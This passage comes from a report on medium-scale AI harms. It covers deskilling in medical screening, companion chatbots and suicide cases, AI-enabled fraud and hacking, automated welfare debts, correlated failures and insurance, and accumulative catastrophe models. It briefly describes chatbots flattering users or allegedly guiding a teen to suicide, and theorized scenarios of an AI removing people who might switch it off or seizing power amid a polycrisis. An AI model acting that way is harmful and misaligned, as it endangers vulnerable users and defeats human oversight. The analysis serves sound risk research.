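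The study had no comparison group, so another change, such as in the mix of patients, might explain the loss. A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found growths of at least 5 millimeters in 29.7 percent of patients before they used the software and in 30.0 percent after they stopped.

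The Norwegian trial had a better design for this question because the researchers planned it in advance and later removed the software, but it doesn't settle the question. Much of the software's benefit in an earlier trial came from growths of 5 millimeters or less, most of which the Norwegian measure excludes. The six experienced doctors also found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it enough to lose much skill.

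Any decline in doctors' unaided detection has to be weighed against the extra adenomas they find with the software. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients with AI and 46.6 percent without it, a gain of 12.5 points. If using AI really does lower doctors' detection rate by six points whenever they work without it, as the Polish figures suggest, more patients would still have an adenoma found than if AI had never been introduced, as long as doctors used the software in at least a third of procedures. This calculation combines results from different countries and treats every adenoma as equally important, although many small ones never become dangerous. It suggests that the decline matters most where doctors have the software only some of the time,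 or lose it after they have come to rely on it.

The benefits in breast screening are better established. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, which is the standard procedure, or with AI support. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. That would be 1,400 more cancers detected for every million women screened. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness.

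AI support also cut the number of readings by 44 percent. This saves scarce staff time but gives radiologists less practice, and the trial wasn't designed to test how well they would read scans without the software after years of using it. Practice matters even while the software is running, because a radiologist who has lost the ability to read a scan unaided can't catch the software's mistakes. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or overlooked a cancer.

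### Which of these harms are neglected?

Teenagers' use of companion chatbots is no longer neglected. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother and other families sued, and the company settled in early 2026. It filed for bankruptcy that October, and within two days state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general later tried to block the sale of users' conversations. They said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. In December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform and would keep it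 running, but wouldn't receive minors' accounts or data. California and New York also have laws on how such chatbots must respond to suicidal users.

This attention followed specific, identifiable deaths, as research on the availability heuristic would predict. Zhang and colleagues measured a gradual loss of contact with other people, which is much harder to base a lawsuit on. This loss also affects adults, while most of the public concern is about children.

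General-purpose chatbots' effect on people in crisis also gets considerable attention. After a family accused ChatGPT of guiding their teenage son to suicide, OpenAI set out 120 days of planned improvements, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI has since added emotional dependence to its standard tests for new models, even though its Preparedness Framework excludes most slow harms. The main gap is independent checking, because outsiders can't examine the conversations behind OpenAI's estimates.

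Sycophancy is a less clear case. It gets plenty of publicity. *Science* published the work by Cheng and colleagues, and outlets including Fortune (2026) covered it. Sycophancy also appears easy to reduce, since Ibrahim and colleagues made their chatbots flattering or neutral by changing the instructions. But researchers have studied the effects of long-term use much less than the flattery itself, and a company that makes its chatbot less agreeable may lose users to one that doesn't.

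Loss of skill is the most likely of these harms to be neglected, but its size is also the least certain. The two colonoscopy studies cover 32 doctors in total and disagree. Sánchez searched four databases of medical research and found only one direct test of whether doctors lose skill. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma will probably never know that the doctor might have found it with the skills they had a few years earlier, so the patient has no reason to sue. Some lost skills don't matter, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which people no longer need because they have GPS. A skill is worth keeping when people need it to catch the software's mistakes or to manage when it fails.

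The main reason to put more effort into this question is that answering it would take few resources. Pedersen and colleagues took their data from a national registry that Norwegian doctors already fill in, so other hospitals with similar records could repeat the test by switching the software off for some procedures. Loss of judgment would be much harder to study. Some of Claude's users asked it whether to leave a partner and accepted the answer, and there is no registry of how well people made such decisions before they had a chatbot to ask.

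## Medium-sized failures in finance, security and public services

Fraud, hacking, wrongful debts and computer outages are easier to measure than lost skill or a slow loss of friends, because they leave somebody without money, data or a service. Each can cause medium-severity harm. Police have units dedicated to some of these failures, while no particular agency is responsible for others.

### Fraud with imitated voices and faces

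In one common scam, a caller pretends to be a grandson who is in jail and needs bail money. Suppose each call costs the scammer $2 in wages and one call in 500 succeeds. The scammer then spends $1,000 for each victim, so people with only $800 to lose aren't worth calling. If software imitates the grandson's voice for 10 cents a call and persuades one person in 250, the cost falls to $25 per victim. Scammers can then make far more calls and profit from people who have little money.

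Criminals have also used AI to imitate people and steal large sums. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with AI imitations of senior colleagues. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), scammers also use AI to make fake social media profiles and identity documents.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. The table uses the center's figures as reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site.

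| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,700 |
| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

Complaints that mention AI thus make up about 4 percent of the losses. Their average loss is nearly twice the overall average, but this doesn't show that AI makes each victim lose more. Investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI, accounted for $632 million of the $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. All investment scams, including those that didn't involve AI, cost $8.6 billion.

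It is hard to tell how much of this money people lost because of AI. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low, and victims who never realize that a voice was synthetic have no reason to mention AI. But some victims would have lost the same money to a human impostor. Suppose AI played a part in a quarter of all reported losses, or $5.2 billion. AI then caused about $1 billion in losses if criminals could have stolen four fifths of that without it, and about $4 billion if they could have stolen only one fifth. Both totals are in the middle range, but a government deciding how much to spend on detecting synthetic voices would want to know which is closer.

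Many people work on fraud. In 2024 the FBI began Operation Level Up to contact people who seem to be losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the FBI has warned more than 8,000 victims and reduced losses by more than $500 million, or roughly $60,000 per person. That estimate depends on how much longer the victims would have kept paying, which nobody can observe. Even so, few safety programs have evidence of savings this large.

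Britain has given banks a stronger reason to help prevent fraud. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most customers tricked by criminals into sending domestic payments, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money pays half of each refund. The rule applies whether or not the criminal used AI, so nobody has to establish that before a customer is refunded.

### Waves of ordinary cyberattacks

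Cheap automation has changed hacking in a similar way. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on computer security, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency did not quantify the rise. The effects ranged from outages to attackers gaining access to victims' systems, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

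The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they exploited known weaknesses. The NCSC concluded that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks are also easy to detect for now, though the agency warned that later tools might be harder to detect.

The NCSC seems to have taken some time to recognize the change. On November 3 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents might come within months. At that point experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later the NCSC said the rise had begun in September.

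Companies in Japan must report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table of recent breaches, shows how many reports cited unauthorized access as the cause.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
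| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports in October was about five times September's. Reports had been rising since June, and the 1,264 from April through September already exceeded the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year (*Double Trouble*, Nippon.com Staff, 2026).

A single attack can produce several reports. When hackers break into a cloud provider, each of its client companies may have to file a report, and the provider may file one too. The October jump could therefore come partly from a few break-ins at shared suppliers. The figures also exclude attacks on government bodies and on industries that report to other ministries, such as finance and telecommunications. *Double Trouble* says that AI probably helped with many of the breaches but gives no proportion.

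Most of the October breaches were small, with 588 of the 830 affecting 100,000 people or fewer. Since April, however, six reports have each involved more than 10 million people, and together they account for at least 60 million of the roughly 260 million records leaked. The 260 million figure is more than twice Japan's population because many people are counted more than once. If each leaked record eventually cost somebody $5 in replacement cards, warning letters and fraud, the damage would be $1.3 billion.

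Japan responded quickly, announcing an emergency package worth 10 billion yen ($63 million) on November 6. ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reports that it includes a rescue team for companies under attack and another team to help vulnerable companies strengthen their defenses. Large companies have also spent heavily. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

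Cybersecurity as a whole is not neglected, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues named weapons and cyberattacks as their greatest concern. But a dental clinic can't hire 1,000 people to fix old software, as a bank can. If standard precautions would stop nearly all of these attacks, then helping small organizations adopt them may prevent more damage per dollar than preparing for a novel attack on a power grid. The two kinds of work overlap, since a power company needs the same basic precautions.

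### Automated decisions about benefits

Governments can do damage on this scale to their own citizens. The two best-known cases involve welfare systems, and both lasted for years.

Australia's "Robodebt" program, which began with a pilot in 2015, searched for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. This method gives wrong results for anyone with irregular work. A woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job has a yearly income of A$26,000. The system would count her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income and collected benefits. It would then send her a debt notice, and she would have to find old payslips to disprove it.

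The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. A federal judge later found that it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each, and had collected A$751 million. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

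The Dutch childcare benefits scandal ran from about 2005 to 2019. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check, and the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. By 2025 the government had recognized more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each was entitled to at least €30,000, a total of at least €1.2 billion. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

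The model did only part of this damage. It helped decide whom officials investigated, but officials and judges interpreted the law to mean that a small error could cost a family its entire benefit. Parents who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove that they had paid €200 of their own share might have to return all €10,000. Under a more lenient rule, the same biased model would still have been unfair but would have ruined far fewer people.

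Both governments had warnings. In 2014 lawyers in an Australian government department advised that averaging income in this way wasn't lawful without new legislation. A Dutch official wrote a similarly critical memo in 2017, and superiors ignored it. The Dutch ombudsman published a report on 232 of the families that same year. Several things delayed a correction:

- Each victim saw only a personal debt, and many assumed that the mistake was their own.
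- The victims had to prove their innocence, often with documents several years old and no money for a lawyer.
- Australian tribunal members ruled against the debts from 2017, but the decisions were private and the government didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the question.
- The highest Dutch administrative court supported the tax authority's strict interpretation until October 2019.

The agencies also had a financial reason not to look for errors. They recorded each debt as public money recovered, so larger errors made their accounts look better. Incident databases miss many harms because nobody records them, but these agencies had a complete list of victims and misread it as a list of debtors.

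A British case from 2025 was discovered much faster. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, compared its child benefit records with travel data and suspended payments to about 23,500 families who seemed to have left the country permanently. The travel data lacked many return journeys. Some parents in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast on vacation and come home through Dublin, so the British records showed only a departure. Journalists found the pattern within weeks. The tax authority apologized and said it would contact families before stopping their payments.

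The families noticed because their money stopped at once and they knew they had come home. A complicated calculation of income from five years earlier is harder to check. The sums were also smaller. Child benefit for one child was about £26 a week, so suspending all 23,500 payments for two months would withhold around £5 million, near the bottom of the middle range. Some of the suspensions were also correct.

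Even a national scandal doesn't guarantee that a government will check its other systems. In August 2025 Australia's ombudsman reported that an automated process had cancelled 964 job seekers' payments between 2022 and 2024. A new law required officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but nobody had updated the software.

None of the Australian or British systems used what most people would now call AI. They show how automation can fail, but newer systems could fail differently. A language model that read each claimant's file might avoid Robodebt's crude averaging. It could also write a plausible, individual explanation for every wrong decision, which would make it harder for victims and their lawyers to recognize a shared error.

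### When many users fail together

Robodebt did so much damage because one mistake applied to everyone with irregular income, whereas a human clerk who misunderstood the rules would have harmed only the people whose files they handled. The same problem arises when thousands of separate organizations rely on one AI model.

Suppose 10,000 companies use AI to pay invoices, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of an error that costs it $1 million. Their expected total loss is 10,000 × 0.001 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. In general, if n users each have a probability p of a failure that causes a loss L, the expected total loss is npL. This total is the same whether or not the companies use the same model.

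The spread around that total does depend on it. Let r be the correlation between any two companies' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the total loss is

np(1 − p)L² × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The first part is the variance if the failures are independent. The part in square brackets accounts for every pair of companies that might fail together. With 10,000 companies there are nearly 50 million pairs, so even a weak correlation across them has a large effect on the total variance. Taking the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation, which expresses the effect in dollars.

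| Correlation r | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $3 million |
| 0.001 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 0.01 | $10 million | $32 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $316 million |

If the companies fail independently, about ten of them will have an error in a typical year, and total losses will be $18 million or less in 99 years out of 100. The simplest way to get a correlation of 0.1 is for nothing to go wrong for 99 years, and then for a faulty update to the shared model to make a tenth of the companies fail in the same year, at a cost of $1 billion. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes from one event near the top of the middle range instead of small losses every year.

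A failure of this type, though not caused by AI, occurred in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover no more than a fifth of that loss.

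The outages of November 2026 are a less certain example. Parekh's *AI: 'Vulnageddon' Arrives, and It's Here to Stay a While* (2026) lists seven in six days, including failures at Microsoft's email service and Chase bank, and an order that grounded every flight in the United States. Many experts suspect that hurried repairs caused the outages. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 security flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, because AI has made flaws much easier to find. Engineers install some emergency fixes within hours, often without full testing. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched fixes were linked to the bank outages and to one at the National Security Agency.

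Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress that there was so far no indication that the outages were related. He may be right that no single attacker or update caused them, but they could still be correlated. If AI exposes hundreds of flaws in widely used software in the same month, every company has to rush to fix them at the same time, and each becomes more likely to break something. This raises r in the formula even if no company's failure causes another's.

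These outages also need to be weighed against the break-ins the repairs prevented. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared the repairs to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems.

### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurance normally works because losses at different customers average out. If the 10,000 companies fail independently, an insurer could charge each of them $1,500 a year and collect $15 million, which would cover the claims in about 95 years out of 100. Adding customers makes the business safer, because the standard deviation falls from about a third of the expected loss with 10,000 companies to about 3 percent with a million.

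With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is ten times the expected loss, no matter how many customers the insurer adds. In the simple case above, the insurer needs about $1 billion on hand for the one bad year. If investors want an extra 5 percent a year for risking that money, the insurer must pay them an extra $50 million a year. That is $5,000 per customer for a policy that pays out $1,000 on average, so few companies would buy it.

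Insurers have been limiting their exposure to AI since late 2025. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder, a technology news site citing the Financial Times. WR Berkley's proposal would exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company whose standard wording many insurers adopt, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that covers any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

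Sources disagree about how far the exclusions have spread. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* cites industry estimates that a large majority of new commercial liability forms contain the new wording. But in July 2026, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* described insurers as still deciding what to do, and suggested that some might charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them. John Doyle, CEO of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If an employee used AI to draft one paragraph of a faulty safety manual, an insurer and its customer could argue for years about whether the claim resulted from AI.

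Insurers have two reasons to exclude AI. InsuranceNewsNet emphasizes the lack of past losses to base prices on. This problem should shrink as claims accumulate, although exclusions will slow that progress by keeping some claims out of insurers' records. Correlated losses are the more lasting problem, because an insurer could know the exact probability of a loss and still be unable to pay if many customers had losses in the same year. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from a single AI provider's mistake.

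Many older policies may cover AI losses without mentioning them. Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, reports that these losses fall under cyber, liability and directors' insurance, so the number of confirmed AI claims understates how much insurers could have to pay. A failure that hit many customers at once could therefore surprise insurers too.

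*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that the US government prepare to cover correlated AI losses too large for private insurers. The proposal is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which nuclear plant operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a limit. If taxpayers cover the worst losses, companies may have less reason to avoid depending on the same AI model. The government could reduce that risk by charging higher fees to companies that have no backup, but it would have to know which models they use.

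### Who is responsible for each failure

If there is no agency, budget or data for a harm, that is a good reason to suspect neglect, though having all three doesn't prove that the harm gets enough effort.

| Failure | Responsible agency | Dedicated budget | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Police and bank regulators | Yes | Good on total losses, poor on AI's share |
| Ordinary cyberattacks | National cybersecurity agencies | Yes, and growing | Partial, with no official count of AI-assisted attacks |
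| Automated public decisions | Mostly the agency that makes the decisions | Small, for outside checks | Detailed, but the agency holds it |
| Correlated AI failures | Financial regulators, for banks and insurers only | None specifically for this | Very little on who depends on which model |

Fraud and cyberattacks pass this first test. Either might still deserve more money, given how much Operation Level Up seems to save and how many attacks basic precautions would stop. But stories about extinction clearly haven't led governments to overlook them.

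Outside supervision of automated decisions is much more limited. After the benefits scandal, the Netherlands created a department in its data protection authority to coordinate oversight of algorithms. Its planned budget was €3.6 million a year by 2026, about 0.3 percent of the minimum compensation for the scandal. Courts and ombudsmen can also intervene, but usually only after people complain.

More effort here would probably achieve a lot, because the simplest check is cheap. Before sending any debt notices, an agency could have independent reviewers check 100 randomly chosen cases by hand against the claimants' payslips. If one notice in ten were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be about one in 38,000. Such a check would have exposed Robodebt's averaging before the government sent hundreds of thousands of notices. It would be less likely to catch very rare errors,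 and an agency that wants the money might ignore the result, so someone outside the agency should run the check and publish the result.

Correlated failures have the weakest supervision. Since January 2025, a European Union law has let financial regulators supervise technology suppliers that many banks depend on. The first list of critical suppliers, published that November, contained 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, sent banks questions after the November 2026 outages, according to The Straits Times. Hospitals, airlines and city governments have no equivalent supervisor for their shared AI suppliers.

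A company could reduce the danger by keeping a second model ready, but testing and maintaining both could be expensive, and two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Measuring the danger would be much cheaper. Regulators could ask large banks, hospitals and public agencies each year which models they rely on, for which tasks, and how long they could operate without them. Regulators couldn't calculate r exactly from the answers, but they would learn where one faulty update could stop many organizations at once.

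## Whether smaller harms can add up to a catastrophe

After a shared AI supplier fails, its customers usually repair the damage and carry on. Some researchers worry that AI could cause so many different harms at once that societies lose the ability to recover. If they are right, middle-severity harms would matter because they make catastrophes possible, as well as because of the damage they do directly.

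### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops this idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive existential risk is the possibility of a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI told to make as many paper clips as possible. It takes over factories and power plants to do so, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off. The disaster has a single cause, which affects every part of society, and nothing slows it down.

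An accumulative risk starts with many AI systems that each disrupt one part of society. The disruptions spread and worsen one another, and each leaves society a little less able to recover. Eventually, a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh traces these steps with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. Researchers also use it to study financial crises and climate change. They look for an initial disturbance, the connections through which it spreads, feedback that amplifies it, and a threshold past which the system changes abruptly. For example, a government might use AI to watch its citizens more closely. If citizens resist, the government might respond with more surveillance, which provokes more resistance and weakens democracy with each round.

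Her main example is a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In it, by 2040, about 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone, many people no longer trust the media or the government, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

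### When damage slows repair

A large number of harms isn't enough to cause a collapse, because societies also repair damage. Suppose we could measure the damage to a society on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means it no longer functions. AI adds 4 points a year, and each year the society repairs 20 percent of the existing damage. The damage stops growing at 20 points, because repairs then remove 4 points a year, and it returns to 20 after any temporary shock.

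Now suppose that damage also slows repair. The society still repairs 20 percent a year when it is healthy, but only 10 percent when the damage is at 50 and nothing at 100. If *D* is the damage and *h* is the new harm each year, the yearly change in damage is

*h* − 0.2*D*(1 − *D*/100).

| New harm per year | Damage settles at | Sudden shock needed to start a collapse | Time to repair half of a small shock |
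|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 11 | 77 points | 4 years |
| 4 points | 28 | 45 points | 7 years |
| 4.9 points | 43 | 14 points | 24 years |
| 6 points | Never settles | None | Never repaired |

Raising yearly harm from 4 points to 4.9 cuts the shock needed for a collapse by more than two thirds. At 6 points a year, the society collapses without any shock, but slowly. Damage takes about 15 years to reach 40 and nearly 20 more to get from 40 to 60, so for a long time the problem seems to be leveling off.

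The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the two versions of the model differ only in whether damage slows repair, and only the version where it does can collapse at 4 points a year. The case for accumulative risk therefore depends much more on this effect than on how many harms AI causes.

### Three related accounts

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, suggests four ways in which AI harms could slow repair:

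- Job losses and inequality cause unrest, which makes a country harder to govern.
- Frequent emergencies use up money, staff and attention, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals.
- Rich and powerful people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so they have less reason to do anything about them.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales thinks one could end with a small group in permanent control, or with competing AI systems making most decisions and nobody able to change course. A polycrisis could also make it easier for an AI to seize power, because a divided society would be slower to notice and resist. In that case, accumulated harms would lead to a decisive catastrophe. He argues only that these scenarios are plausible enough to investigate, much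 as NASA studies how a space mission might fail.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that doesn't require any attack, accident or sudden collapse. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human workers to function. If AI did the work, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people. The economy could grow quickly while this happened. People might stay comfortable but lose their influence, or AI-run businesses might eventually outbid them for land and energy.

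In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) discuss existential risk in general. They think researchers concentrate too much on hazards, such as an asteroid or a superintelligent AI, and too little on the weaknesses that let a hazard destroy a society. They express risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. In an earthquake, the shaking is the hazard, weak buildings are the vulnerability, and the exposure is those buildings' location in an earthquake zone. Reducing vulnerability can protect against several hazards at once. For example, a hospital's backup generator supplies power whether a storm, a cyberattack or a faulty software update caused the outage. The apocalypses are "boring" because past civilizations often declined slowly, without a spectacular cause.

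| Account | What builds up | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | Damage from many AI systems | A shock causes an irreversible collapse |
| Polycrisis | AI harms that weaken society's response to one another | Permanent rule by a few, loss of control to AI, or an AI takeover |
| Gradual disempowerment | Dependence on AI in place of people | People permanently lose influence, perhaps without a crisis |
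| Boring apocalypses | Weaknesses of any origin | Even a minor hazard can start a collapse |

Preventing fraud, accidents and cyberattacks should reduce the risk of a polycrisis, but it could do little about gradual disempowerment. It might even speed up disempowerment, because companies would replace people with AI sooner if the AI worked reliably.

### How job loss might weaken institutions

All four accounts include a slow trend of job loss. It begins when AI takes over tasks faster than workers can move into new ones, so unemployment rises or wages fall. More of a country's income then goes to the owners of AI and less to workers, but the accounts differ on what happens after that.

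Bales expects inequality to cause unrest. He draws on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to argue that inequality makes more people compete for a limited number of elite positions. Those who fail may try to overthrow the people in power, with support from a resentful public. This unrest leaves the government with less capacity for other problems.

Kulveit and colleagues worry more about governments that no longer need their citizens. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to educate people and keep them productive. One funded by taxes on AI companies might behave more like an oil-rich state that can ignore public opinion. Paying everyone a basic income would relieve poverty but make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

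Liu and colleagues suggest an indirect effect, in which anxiety about automation leads to rushed laws and makes countries less willing to cooperate on other dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more direct path, in which people lose so much paid work that they can't afford to live.

### What the 2026 employment data show

The latest American figures show little sign of mass job loss. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though economists had expected them to add more than 90,000.

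The fall in unemployment is less reassuring than it looks, because it happened as the labor force shrank, not because more people were working. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 over the year, while the labor force (people who have a job or are looking for one) shrank by 1 million. The number of people with jobs therefore fell by roughly 100,000.

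AI may not be the reason. An economist quoted by Carbonaro points to an aging workforce and lower immigration, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* mentions high interest rates and inflation. Wages rose 3.0 percent over the year, more slowly than prices, which could mean that AI has weakened workers' bargaining power or just that inflation was high. Investment in AI also helped manufacturers add jobs.

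Losses are easier to see in particular kinds of work. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) cites a study of online freelancing in which job posts for writing and coding fell by 21 percent relative to posts for manual-intensive work after ChatGPT's release. The study concerns early AI tools, and some of the affected freelancers may have found other work.

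The United States has about 166 million workers, so losing 40 percent of jobs by 2040, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, would eliminate 66 million jobs, or more than 4 million a year. American companies cut millions of jobs every quarter in normal times and create about as many. The danger would come if they stopped creating new jobs that people could do. This would show up late in national totals, so researchers should also follow workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and record whether those who lose their jobs find work at similar pay.

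### Which steps have happened before

The link between job loss and political breakdown has some historical support. In the early 1930s, about a quarter of American workers and an even larger share of German workers were unemployed. German democracy collapsed, but the United States kept holding elections and created new protections for workers. Mass unemployment can help destroy a government, but the outcome also depends on a country's existing institutions.

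The comparison with oil states has a similar weakness. Many governments funded mainly by oil are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Existing democracies might also survive a shift from taxing wages to taxing AI companies, at least if voters still controlled how the government spent the money.

There is good evidence that failures can spread through connected systems. In August 2003, a blackout that began with a few power lines in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. But most had electricity again within two days, because crews could still travel, communicate and get help from places that had power.

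The last step, a permanent worldwide collapse of civilization, has never happened. Earlier collapses were regional, and people elsewhere carried on. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, which is how a health crisis in one region became a global emergency in 2020. Those connections can spread harm quickly, but they also helped scientists share the virus's genetic code and develop vaccines within a year, and the pandemic didn't cause a general collapse.

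### Would people stop it in time?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers called Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. The professionals whose jobs AI threatens may be better able to organize, as Hollywood writers did in their 2023 strike. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's worker protections could soften job losses there, which would make a single worldwide decline less likely.

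Jedlička's criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest but expect AI to help governments suppress it. The Luddites didn't stop the machines either. Jedlička also thinks resistance to AI could turn into violent conflict, which might do as much damage as the decline it prevented. He warns against survivorship bias, the error of judging only from cases that turned out well. People can look back on thousands of years of successful adaptation only because no earlier failure wiped everyone out.

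Kulveit and colleagues also reply that noticing the problem may not be enough. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that money on lobbying, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its rivals. Both pressures exist today, but they don't always stop governments from acting. Tobacco companies had plenty of money for lobbying and still had to pay US states billions of dollars.

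Societies seem to adapt much faster to some harms than to others. Japan announced an emergency package within weeks of the jump in data breaches in October 2026, but governments took decades to act on lead. An event that draws attention to a harm can even leave a society safer than before. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic AI accident might lead to rules that prevent other harms, but he sets such effects aside because he is studying how things could go badly wrong. His argument therefore can't establish whether AI harms make one another worse on balance.

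Federal AI policy gives job loss little attention despite strong public concern. If job losses sped up, laws to address them would probably come late, as they did with lead.

### What could prove it wrong

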